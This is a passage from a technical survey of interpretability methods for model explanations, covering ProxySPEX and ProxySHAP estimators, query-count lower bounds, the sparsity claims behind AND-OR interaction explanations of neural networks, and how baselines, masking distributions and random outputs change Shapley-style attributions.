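The other case study includes a numerical test on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. A head is a unit that carries out one attention step. Butler and colleagues took three layers at a time, or 96 heads, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 questions about US history with each of 5,000 random subsets of heads switched off. This took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They then used each method to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced models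 on the remaining 111 questions. The models chosen by ProxySPEX were more accurate than those chosen by LASSO or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in deeper layers.

Some tasks can be done without estimating interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the heads that the same model uses for mathematics. A method that scores each head separately did about as well with 300 queries as ProxySPEX did with 500, and it searched all 1,024 heads while ProxySPEX searched 96. The comparison puts ProxySPEX at a disadvantage, because it had a tenth of the queries that Butler and colleagues had used for 96 heads.

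### ProxySHAP: correcting the proxy

Interactions read from a proxy describe the proxy, which may differ from the model. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, adds a correction. Because the indices are linear, the model's score for a group S is the sum of two scores:

I_S(model) = I_S(proxy) + I_S(model − proxy).

ProxySHAP computes the first exactly from the leaves of the trees, using the formula in the previous section. The second is the score of the *residual*, the proxy's error on each masked input. ProxySHAP estimates this score with SHAP-IQ's random sampling.

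Suppose a proxy for the loan rule gives our applicant 50 points instead of 60 and makes no other errors. The proxy's score for income and record is 30. The residual is 10 for this applicant and 0 on the other seven masked inputs, so its score is 5. Adding the two scores gives the correct value, 35. Sampling the residuals is more accurate than sampling the full outputs because the residuals are small. After 1,000 draws, the typical error is 0.4 points instead of 3.

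With many features, though, the correction can add more error than it removes. ProxySHAP usually draws a mask by choosing how many features to keep, with every number from 0 to n equally likely, and then choosing a random set of that size. Consider the Shapley interaction of a group of k features, and the mask that keeps exactly those features:

1. In the index's formula, this mask has the weight 1/(n − k + 1).
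2. The chance of drawing it is 1/[(n + 1) × C(n, k)], where C(n, k) is the number of groups of size k. For large n, this chance shrinks like 1/n^(k+1).
3. Sampling multiplies the output by the weight divided by the chance, which grows like n^k.
4. The mask's contribution to the variance is the chance times the square of this multiplier, which grows like n^(2k) / n^(k+1) = n^(k−1).
5. Averaging over M masks divides the variance by M.

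For a triple among 100 features, the mask turns up once in 16 million draws, and its output then gets a weight of 166,650. Thies and colleagues prove that, for k of two or more, the variance grows no faster than n^(k−1)/M when the outputs stay bounded. They also show that the variance can grow this fast, using a model that always outputs 1. All of this model's interactions are zero, but the estimates still scatter around zero. The theorem assumes fresh masks for the correction, while ProxySHAP reuses the masks used to train the proxy because this works better in practice.

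Going from 30 to 300 features therefore multiplies the variance by 10 for pairs and by 100 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. For longer inputs, they advise it only if M is much larger than n^(k−1), which meant more than 10,000 queries in their experiments with medium-sized inputs.

They compared the estimators on 54 datasets of tables, images, text and molecules. ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both few and many queries. ProxySPEX had previously been best with few queries, and KernelSHAP-IQ with many. ProxySHAP's squared error was often several orders of magnitude smaller. Tuning the trees also helped. On two datasets with more than 1,600 features, 2,000 shallow trees did much better than the default of 100 deeper ones.

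Errors can be measured only where the exact values are known, which limits what these tests cover. For datasets with up to 25 features, Thies and colleagues could run the model on every masked input. For larger tables, they explained boosted-tree models, whose interactions they could compute exactly. They used such models for 24 of the 54 datasets, including all those with more than 35 features, and this choice may favour a proxy made of trees. The only text dataset has 14 features.

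ProxySHAP still did best on neural networks with fewer features and on artificial functions with 70 and 90 features. It also did better than ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method on CLIP, with 60 to 72 image patches and words as features. The right answer was unknown for CLIP, so Thies and colleagues measured how the model's output changed as they inserted or deleted the features each explanation ranked highest. The correction did not improve the CLIP results and made the computation about ten times slower.

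### How many queries any method needs

Better estimators have repeatedly reduced the number of queries needed, but Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) argued in *The Query Channel* that this number cannot fall below a certain minimum. They treat an explanation as a message that reaches the analyst through the model's outputs, and apply the theory of communication over noisy channels.

Suppose s of n features matter, and the output is a weighted sum of those present plus random noise. Identifying the right set out of C(n, s) possibilities takes log₂ C(n, s) bits of information. If one query supplies at most c bits, the number of queries T must satisfy

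T ≥ log₂ C(n, s) / c, which is roughly (s/c) × log₂(n/s).

In the simplest case, the most information a query can supply, c, is ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits. When the two variances are equal, this is half a bit. Finding 5 relevant features among 1,000 takes 43 bits, so it requires at least 86 queries.

Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if an explanation requires more than c bits per query, the probability of error approaches 1 as the problem grows. This holds for every choice of masks and every method of analysing the outputs, regardless of computing power. They also prove that, in the linear model with noise, a method that tries every possible set succeeds almost surely if the explanation requires fewer than c bits per query and there are enough queries.

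The result is less clear for ordinary neural networks, most of which always give the same output for the same input. With no noise, the formula for c sets no limit. Karakaya and Ercetin therefore count the interactions that a linear explanation leaves out as noise. They describe this as a worst case that gives a lower bound on the information per query. The true amount may be higher, so fewer queries than the formula implies might be enough.

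The first experiment used artificial data with 12 features, of which two mattered. Searching all 66 pairs began to find the right one at about the predicted number of queries. LASSO, which resembles LIME's regression, needed more queries, and ordinary regression on all features needed the most. With enough queries for the pair search but too few for LASSO, the outputs contained enough information to identify the two features, but LASSO failed to extract it.

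The next experiment used a photograph of an astronaut, divided into patches, and an artificial model that summed the brightness of the face and added noise. With 300 queries, the explanation located the face well when there were far fewer than 150 patches, but its match with the truth fell quickly as the number of patches approached 300. This regression would struggle there anyway, because it has about as many unknowns as outputs, so the failure need not reflect a limit on all methods. A further test with LASSO fits the theory better, because the explanation deteriorated once identifying the right patches took more bits than the queries supplied, according to a separate estimate.

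They also added interactions between pairs of features to a noise-free linear model, and used fewer queries than features. Neither LASSO nor ordinary regression reliably found the relevant features, even when the linear part was clearly stronger than the interactions. Ignoring interactions can therefore also make the scores of single features unreliable.

Methods that fit interactions avoid this problem, but they have more to identify. By the same calculation, picking 200 terms from the single features, pairs and triples among 100 features takes about 2,200 bits, or some 4,400 queries at half a bit each. Fewer queries are needed if the interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large interaction is likely only where the interactions among its subsets are also large.

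## Whether a few interactions explain a neural network

SPEX and ProxySPEX work only if most interactions are close to zero. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University claims that this is true of neural networks in general. The group holds that a trained network's output on an input equals the sum of a short list of AND and OR interactions, and that these are the patterns the network uses to reach its output. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 30 papers in this research programme. *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* (Zhou, Ren and Zhang, 2025) discusses whether interactions can serve as a "first-principles explanation" of a network.

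### Choosing the AND and OR terms

As we saw at the start, many different lists of AND terms (all features in the group present) and OR terms (at least one present) reproduce the same network exactly. The group picks the list whose terms have the smallest total size:

1. Split every masked output into v_and(T) = ½v(T) + γ_T and v_or(T) = ½v(T) − γ_T, where the numbers γ_T are free to vary.
2. Compute the AND terms as the Möbius coefficients of v_and.
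3. Compute the OR terms from v_or with present and masked features swapped: I_or(S) = −Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v_or(all features except T).
4. Adjust the γ_T until the sum of |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)| over all groups S is as small as possible.

This works well for several of the toy rules. The OR rule for fever and cough becomes a single OR term of 80, because three AND terms would have a total size of 240. XOR becomes an OR term of 80 and an AND term of −80, with a total size of 160 instead of 320. The loan rule keeps its three AND terms of 10, 20 and 30.

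The penalty cannot, however, show that the additive rule has no interactions. In that rule, fever and cough add 40 points each and do not interact. The number of symptoms present always equals (fever AND cough) + (fever OR cough), counting each as 1 if true and 0 if false. An AND term of 40 and an OR term of 40 therefore give the same outputs as two separate effects of 40. Both lists have two terms and a total size of 80, so they receive the same penalty.

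Möbius coefficients also amplify noise, which is why SPEX avoids them. If the errors in the outputs are independent, the error in an interaction of order k has 2^k times the variance of the error in a single output, so at order ten the typical error is 32 times as large. According to *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), the procedure therefore also learns a small noise term and removes it before computing the interactions.

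### How short the list is

If every interaction term is allowed, the terms can match any function exactly by algebra alone, even an untrained network. So evidence about trained networks has to come from how few terms are enough to match their outputs.

In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) counted the terms in four image classifiers, a network that recognises 3D objects, and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used ten features per input, or nine for the 3D objects, and allowed a small tolerance for error in matching each output. Ten features allow 2,048 terms. The average number of *salient* terms, those larger than the tolerance, ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models, and larger models did not have noticeably more. The 100 largest terms, plus a constant, reproduced the outputs on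 all masked inputs with an R² of 0.997.

Ten features are very few, however, and longer inputs appear to need much longer lists. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the top 3% to 5% of terms were enough for a close match on multiple-choice questions. Their example question has 13 words, including the options. Kang independently checked sparsity, using only AND terms, on a tree model for breast cancer and two language models.

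| Test | Features | Possible terms | Terms needed | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Ren and Lou | 10 | 2,048 | 100 | R² of 0.997 |
| Qin and colleagues | 13 | 16,384 | about 490 to 820 | small error |
| Kang | about 20 | about 1 million | a few thousand | R² near 1 |

The models and standards of accuracy differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the number of terms needed grows, even as it becomes a smaller fraction of the possible terms. Several hundred terms compress 8,192 masked outputs well, but a person could hardly use them as an explanation of a 13-word question. However, Kang found that low-order terms account for most of the match, so a reader who accepts a rougher fit can use a shorter list.

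### The sparsity proof

The group has also tried to prove that trained networks must have short lists. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, assumed that there are no interactions above some order, that the average output rises as more features are present, and that it does not fall too steeply when features are masked. The 2026 proof drops the limit on the order. It uses only the average outputs v̄(0), v̄(1), …, v̄(n), where v̄(k) is the average over all masked inputs with exactly k features present, and sets two conditions:

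- *Monotonicity*: v̄(k) rises with k.
- *Smoothness*: |v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| is at most C/n, for some constant C, after scaling the outputs to lie roughly between 0 and 1.

The loan rule's averages are 0, 3.3, 13.3 and 60, so the rule is monotonic. The averages rise in steps of 3.3, 10 and 46.7. Successive steps differ by at most 36.7 points, or 0.61 of the full score, so the rule meets the smoothness condition if C is at least 1.8. XOR has averages of 0, 80 and 0, so it is not monotonic.

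The argument then runs as follows:

1. All AND terms of the same order have the same chance of being active when k random features are present, and the same goes for OR terms. The averages therefore depend only on the sum of the terms at each order.
2. Find the smallest such sums, ignoring their signs, that reproduce the averages within the tolerance ε. Call their total M.
3. Positive and negative terms of the same order partly cancel in these sums. Let η be the fraction of the terms' total size that survives the cancellation, so that the total size is M/η.
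4. Each salient term is larger than ε, so there can be at most M/(ηε) of them.

The proof's weak point is η, which the two conditions do not determine. If a function of ten features meets both conditions, it still meets them after 1 is added to the AND terms for half of the 252 groups of five features and subtracted from those for the other half, because the averages stay the same. But the function can then have 252 more interactions. Zhang, Ren and Lou therefore measured η. It was above 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs to language models and 86.9% of inputs to image classifiers. But measuring η requires first extracting the interactions, and the proof should explain how many there are.

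M also comes partly from simulation. Zhang, Ren and Lou drew 10,000 random sequences of averages for each setting and reported the value that 95% of them stayed below. The simulation and the measurements of η give a plausible reason why many networks have short lists, but they don't guarantee that a particular network has one.

Zhang, Ren and Lou report that both conditions hold for most inputs in the models they tested. In the 2023 study, which used ten words from each of 1,000 passages, the average output was monotonic for 84.5% to 89.9% of inputs to three language models. These models averaged 29 to 51 salient AND terms, well below the calculated limits of 184 to 293. Inputs whose average output was not monotonic also had fairly few terms, averaging 43 to 80, so sparsity does not require monotonicity.

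It is uncertain how fast the limit grows as inputs get longer. By the group's theorem, it is roughly proportional to n^p, where n is the number of input features and p is estimated from experiments. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) estimate p at 0.9 to 1.2 in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, while Ren, Zhang and colleagues estimate it at 1.9 to 2.2. For 100 features, n^p is about 63 at the lowest estimate and 25,000 at the highest.

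Ren, Gao and colleagues also list cases where AND terms are not sparse. Explaining a network that recognises sky if any of ten patches is blue takes 1,023 AND terms, which is a good reason to allow OR terms. Parity functions are not sparse even with OR terms, but the group considers such tasks untypical of classification.

### Whether interactions recur

A short list of interactions could still be different for every input, and would then summarise outputs without revealing any general pattern. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, acknowledged that there was no solid guarantee that interactions represent meaningful concepts. They therefore tested whether the same interactions recur across inputs and consistently favour the same category, and found that they usually do.

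In the 2026 paper, Zhang, Ren and Lou built a dictionary of the 100 most frequent salient interactions across 50 photographs of people with glasses from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The dictionary covered an average of 83.0% of the salient interactions in each photograph. For 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D objects, the average was 68.7%. Nine features allow about 1,000 terms, so a random dictionary of 100 terms would cover about 10%. Coverage may be high partly because each dictionary was tested on the inputs used to build it. The result also depends on people having marked the nose, mouth and other parts of each face. Without these labels, "feature 3" could be a nose in one photograph and a cheek in another.

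Interactions also recur across networks. Two pairs of language models that predicted the same next word shared many interactions, especially those of orders one and two. However, Zhang, Ren and Lou extracted these interactions with a method designed to find ones that networks share, from *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024). Chen and colleagues developed it because the earlier interactions generalized poorly, which made it hard to accept them as faithful patterns. They report that their interactions were sparser and generalized better than the original Möbius coefficients. The list of interactions therefore depends on the extraction method as well as the network.

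Zhang, Ren and Lou measured generalization by training two copies of the image classifier VGG-16 on separate halves of a dataset. They counted an interaction as generalizable if it was salient in both networks with the same sign. The generalizable share of the effect was more than 70% for single features but only 33% for interactions of order six. Over all orders, it was 42.7% for positive interactions and 31.6% for negative ones, so more than half of the total effect did not generalize.

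Some of the decline in agreement at higher orders comes from how the terms are calculated. If the two networks' outputs differ by small independent amounts, the typical difference between their single-feature terms is 1.4 times the typical difference between their outputs, and for terms of order six it is 8 times. High-order terms would agree less often even if the networks had learned equally general patterns at every order.

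### How interactions change during training

Zhang, Lin and colleagues followed the interactions of seven networks during training on six datasets of images, text and 3D objects. Before training, most of the total interaction strength was at medium orders, in large part because there are more medium-sized groups of features than small or large ones. Ten features, for example, form 252 groups of five but only ten groups of one and one group of ten. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions faded and low-order ones grew. In the second, the networks learned interactions of gradually increasing order.

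Soon after the second phase began, the gap between the networks' errors on training data and on new data widened, the usual sign of overfitting. Accuracy on new data was still rising, so the networks were learning useful patterns while overfitting. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the interactions added during overfitting were mostly of medium order, like those of an untrained network.

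Ren, Zhang and colleagues explain this mathematically by treating training as a regression that fits the network's final interactions while random noise disturbs each term. The noise has variance 2^k σ² at order k, and σ² shrinks as training proceeds. While σ² is large, high-order terms add more error than they remove, so the best solution keeps them small. As σ² falls, terms of higher and higher order become worth including.

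The predicted distributions closely match those of real networks at successive stages of the second phase. But Ren, Zhang and colleagues took the final interactions from the trained network and chose σ² at each stage to give the best match. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the order in which interactions appear than for falling noise as the cause.

### Prompt sensitivity in language models

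Small changes in formatting can change a language model's answer. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a model correctly identified which of four animals does not lay eggs, but chose a wrong one when the prompt contained "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

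Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using five prompt templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. For each salient interaction, they divided the change between two templates by the average size of the two values:

|I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|)/2).

The sensitivity score is the average of this ratio. It is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction changes sign. The models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Even the lowest score, for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is what we would get if every interaction grew or shrank by a factor of about 4.5.

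When the answer changed, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign and fewer than 7% stayed similar. Most were also unstable when the answer stayed the same. Sensitivity was lower in instruction-trained models, in larger models, and when prompts included worked examples. It was higher in mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts. All these differences were largest for low-order interactions, although those were the most stable. The ranking of models hardly depended on the threshold for salience, and models with lower sensitivity also gave more consistent answers.

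Qin and colleagues conclude that output tests miss unreliable patterns inside the models. But the interactions may instead be less stable than the behaviour they describe. A model can give the same answer with a slightly different probability, and small shifts in the masked outputs add up in high-order interactions. An interaction among nine words combines 512 outputs, so independent shifts would be about 23 times as large in the interaction as in one output. This could explain why high-order interactions were the most sensitive. To separate the two explanations, one could add random shifts of the same size to the outputs for a single prompt and measure how much the interactions change.

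### A matching list and the network's own computation

The lists depend on choices made before the calculation. For images, Zhang, Ren and Lou divided an early layer of the network into 25 blocks, used the ten most active as features, and left the other 15 unmasked. For text, they selected meaningful phrases by hand. The masking value also affects the lists, since the interaction in the AND rule disappears if the baseline patient has a fever.

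There seems to be no published critique devoted to the programme, and much of the supporting evidence comes from people close to it. For example, Wen Shen, the corresponding author of the prompt-sensitivity study, also co-wrote the 2023 sparsity proof. Kang and colleagues, who are outside the group, object that the amplified noise "limits practicality" and recommend fitting a Fourier explanation first, then calculating the AND interactions from it. The group addresses this noise with the correction described above.

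A more basic objection comes from the group's own criticism of explanations based on simpler substitute models. Ren, Zhang and colleagues point out that two models with matching outputs need not use the same patterns. They consider interactions different because they are sparse, match outputs exactly and recur, but an AND-OR list is also a substitute model that matches outputs. For example, a network could implement XOR by counting the symptoms and checking whether the total is one. The list would contain an OR term of 80 and an AND term of −80, although the network computes neither OR nor AND.

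Zhang, Ren and Lou partly accept this point in their 2026 paper. They call interactions "primitive inference patterns", but also write that AND-OR terms are not the only possible representation and are not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. They describe their method as projecting the network's patterns onto the space of interactions.

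## The choices that remain with the analyst

Every analytic method needs choices like those that Zhang's group made about features and masking. Each of the following can change the result:

| Choice | Two of the options | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Output to explain | log-odds or probability | two features have no interaction, or one of 28 points |
| Units that count as features | repayment record and savings as two columns or one | the loan rule has an interaction of order three, or only a pair |
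| Baseline | (0, 0) or (1, 0), for x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | the interaction is 1 or 0 |
| Treatment of absent features | marginal or conditional | an unused copy of a feature gets nothing, or half the credit |
| Path | straight line, or x₁ first and then x₂ | x₁ gets ½ or 0 of the product x₁x₂ |
| Propagation rule | basic or w² | the debt scores −10 or 2 |
| Index | Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap | savings alone score 0 or −5 |
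| Maximum order | two or three, with Shapley-Taylor | income and record score 30 or 20 |

The last three rows use the lending examples from earlier sections.

### Output, units and path

A classifier's output can be a probability or its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of approval to the chance of rejection. Suppose an applicant starts with log-odds of −4, and a steady income and a clean record each add 2. The probability of approval is then 1.8% with neither feature, 11.9% with one and 50% with both. It is correct to say both that the features don't interact in log-odds and that they have an interaction of 50 − 11.9 − 11.9 + 1.8 = 28 percentage points in probability.

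The analyst has more choices with language models. Sarpong and Commey list the score of a single token, the probability of a whole sequence and the correctness of the answer as possible outputs. The features can be parts of words, words, sentences or whole documents.

The choice of which features to treat as one unit can change the order of an interaction. If the lender stores the record and savings in one column, the loan rule has a coefficient of 10 for income and 50 for income with the new column. The rule no longer has the 30-point interaction of order three, although every applicant with both of the merged features or neither still gets the same score.

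Gradient methods also need a path. For x₁x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature ½. If we instead raise x₁ first and then x₂, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because the derivative with respect to x₁ equals x₂, which is still 0 while x₁ rises. The attributions add up to 1 along any path, so efficiency doesn't determine which one to use. Symmetry favours the straight line, but some methods use other paths. In Guided Integrated Gradients, for example, the path depends on the model's gradients.

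### Two baselines for one product

The baseline can decide whether there is an interaction at all. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), masking gives:

| Baseline | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | m({1}) | m({2}) | m({1, 2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the baseline (0, 0), the whole output is an interaction. With the baseline (1, 0), masking x₁ changes nothing because x₁ already has its baseline value, so the whole output is an effect of x₂ alone.

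A formula from Fumagalli and colleagues gives an interaction of (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) for any baseline (b₁, b₂). The interaction is ¼ for the baseline (½, ½) and −1 for (2, 0). An analyst who is free to pick the baseline can therefore get an interaction of any size and either sign from the same model and prediction.

Sarpong and Commey consider the answers for (0, 0) and (1, 0) equally valid, because they belong to different comparisons. They see dependence on the baseline as a fault only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the result as the one true attribution. That seems right for a lender who knows which applicant to compare with, but it is less helpful when no baseline has an obvious meaning.

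Images are the standard example. With an all-black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network recognises a black cat by its fur. If the baseline is instead the average image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train image classifiers, pixels that match its uniform grey score zero. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which switching from an all-zero baseline to an average one reversed the sign of most features' attributions.

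### Marginal or conditional replacement

Earlier sections used two ways of averaging over data. *Marginal* (or interventional) replacement draws the missing values from all cases, while *conditional* (or observational) replacement draws them only from cases that share the known values.

They differ most when one feature copies another. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which the model is f = x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁. Both features are 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half. The average output is ½ and the output for the case (1, 1) is 1, so the difference to explain is ½.

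- *Marginal.* If we know only that x₂ = 1, we still draw x₁ from all cases, and the average output stays at ½. So x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets ½.
- *Conditional.* In every case with x₂ = 1, x₁ is also 1, so knowing x₂ raises the average output to 1. Each feature gets ¼, half of the total.

In the same example, the model f = x₁x₂ gives the same output as f = x₁ in every case that can occur, because 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1.

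| Model | Replacement | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | m({1, 2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | marginal | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | marginal | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| x₁ | conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ | −½ |
| x₁x₂ | conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ | −½ |

Marginal replacement distinguishes the two formulas, but only by evaluating them on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. Conditional replacement cannot distinguish them and assigns an interaction to a model that uses a single feature.

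Janzing and colleagues give the best argument for the marginal version. They distinguish a real person's features from the numbers entered into the model. A person's income and savings may influence each other, but only the input numbers cause the model's output, and we can change any of them while leaving the others alone. The effect of setting some inputs by hand is exactly the marginal average, and we can calculate it without knowing how the real features influence one another.

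Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP, their Shapley-value method, with conditional averages and used marginal averages as an approximation. Contrary to a common view, Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages are the right quantity to compute. They wrote partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP by bringing the approximation closer to the conditional averages.

Under conditional replacement, x₂ can get credit even though it never changes the model's output. Janzing and colleagues explain that this doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function, not to the model, and the conditional value function does change when x₂ becomes known. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object more broadly that the versions of the Shapley value in use give such different results that the uniqueness theorem becomes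 meaningless. They propose going back to a single baseline and prove a uniqueness theorem for that version, but the analyst still has to choose the baseline.

The strongest argument for conditional replacement is that marginal replacement runs the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how much harm this does. They generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden yes/no value. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a tree-based detector that identified every outlier, then checked whether the first five features received the five highest Shapley values.

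With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level. The error rate was far lower with conditional replacement. Marginal replacement causes these errors because it mixes values from different cases, which breaks the agreement between features and turns ordinary cases into outliers. Developers can also build models that exploit such unrealistic inputs to hide which features the models' real decisions depend on.

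The test favours conditional replacement in two ways. First, the model detects broken correlations, and this kind of model is disrupted most when masking breaks correlations. Second, Frye and colleagues knew the distribution that had generated the data, so they could draw the missing values correctly. An analyst with real data has to estimate that distribution. According to the 2020 paper *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, exact conditional values for d features require 2^d different distributions, or about a million for 20 features.

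Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither marginal nor conditional scores are right in general. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and let each applicant change up to ten features to their average values, starting with those that an explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much more when applicants followed the marginal scores than when they followed the conditional ones. In a second experiment, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes, because they gave some credit to genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones.

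The loan result was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds change when an applicant sets that feature to the average. Real applicants can rarely change one feature without changing others. For the genes, Chen and colleagues found that a different training penalty made the model itself spread its weights over correlated genes, so an analyst can change the model instead of the explanation.

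They also show that conditional scores depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health records of about 25,500 people. When they added body mass index, which the model had never used, to the explanation, it received credit and the other features' scores became relatively smaller. Crediting unused features can help analysts find out whether a model relies indirectly on a feature that its developers excluded, such as sex, but it misrepresents the model's formula.

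Conditional replacement is the worse choice for claims about interactions, because it can report them in models that only add features or use just one. Marginal replacement avoids this error, but the interactions it finds may matter only for inputs that never occur, like the ½ for x₁x₂. Computing both at least shows where the answer depends on correlations. Practice is still divided. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal scores as the default for tree models, supplemented by conditional scores when columns have a meaningful relationship. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, warns that ignoring strong dependence between features leads to misleading conclusions.

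### Tests of explanations need baselines too

The usual tests of which explanations are most faithful don't settle these questions. They also replace parts of the input, so their results depend on a baseline too.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024; posted online in December 2025) examined the two most popular tests for image explanations. *Deletion* replaces an image's pixels with the baseline, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and measures how quickly the model's score falls. *Insertion* starts from an image containing only the baseline, restores the pixels in the same order, and measures how quickly the score rises. The study used 11 baselines, including noise, a single colour, local averages and shuffled pixels, on more than 20,000 explanations of two image classifiers.

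The ranking of explanation methods under Deletion changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could pick a baseline that favours a particular method. Insertion gave more stable rankings, but this was because, on average, 80% of its score came from images far from anything in the training data. The test therefore mostly measures how quickly a method reaches images that resemble the training data.

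The problem arises even with a linear model. Picard and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients and occlusion are among the best methods for such a model under Deletion if the baseline is zero, but that methods based on the plain derivative are best if the baseline instead adds random noise. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10), setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 10, so x₂ should rank first. If noise is added instead, x₁ should rank first, because the same amount of noise has three times as much effect through x₁.

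They also checked whether the baselines remove information as intended. For most baselines, the network confidently assigned a class to an image made up of the baseline alone. A grey square looks empty to a person, but it can still raise a network's score for some class. Standard baselines that removed more information also produced images that looked less like the training data.

The R² scores reported for SPEX and similar methods have the same limitation. They measure how well an explanation reproduces the model's outputs under one way of masking the input, so a high score does not show that this way of masking was sensible.

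### Outputs that change from run to run

All the theorems so far assume that the model always returns the same output for the same input. Language models usually choose each token at random from a list of likely ones, so a repeated question can get a different answer. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) worked out which guarantees of the Shapley value still hold when the output can vary.

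With two features, the Shapley values are

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})],

φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({1})].

When we add the two features' Shapley values, v({1}) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and should cancel. But if we run the model separately for each term, it might return 0.8 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The sum is then off by ½ × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1, and efficiency fails.

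Naudot and colleagues prove that the symmetry and dummy axioms still hold, but in a weak sense. A feature gets a score of zero if adding it never changes the observed outputs. When outputs are random, they will usually vary by chance even if the added word has no effect, so such a word will usually get a small nonzero score.

The simplest remedy is to run the model once on each masked input and reuse the stored result wherever the formula needs it. This restores all three properties and reduces the number of runs from n × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten features. But the scores then describe one set of random draws, and another analyst who repeats the calculation will get different scores. Naudot and colleagues point out that stored outputs can make a model seem less random than it is.

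Averaging several answers for each masked input reduces the noise but doesn't restore efficiency if the analyst draws new answers every time. Storing and reusing the averages would do both, but would take several times as much computation. Even then, the analyst should report how much the scores vary.

Naudot and colleagues tried their methods on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave it lists of symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. Scores from stored outputs stayed close to those from fresh outputs across lists of different lengths, while scores from removing one symptom at a time were less consistent. They set the randomness low, so the test gives little evidence about models that give more varied answers.

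The experiment also shows how much the scores can depend on which output the analyst chooses to explain. The model answered in words, but the scores had to be calculated from numbers, so Naudot and colleagues used a second model to rate how similar each answer was to the original. A symptom's score therefore depends partly on how the second model rates similarity.

### Ways to reduce the choices

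Sarpong and Commey conclude in their 2026 survey that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". Each method defines importance through some combination of value function, baseline, path, masking distribution and propagation rule. If two methods differ in these choices, a disagreement between them may reveal nothing about the model. Researchers have suggested several ways to make the choices less arbitrary.

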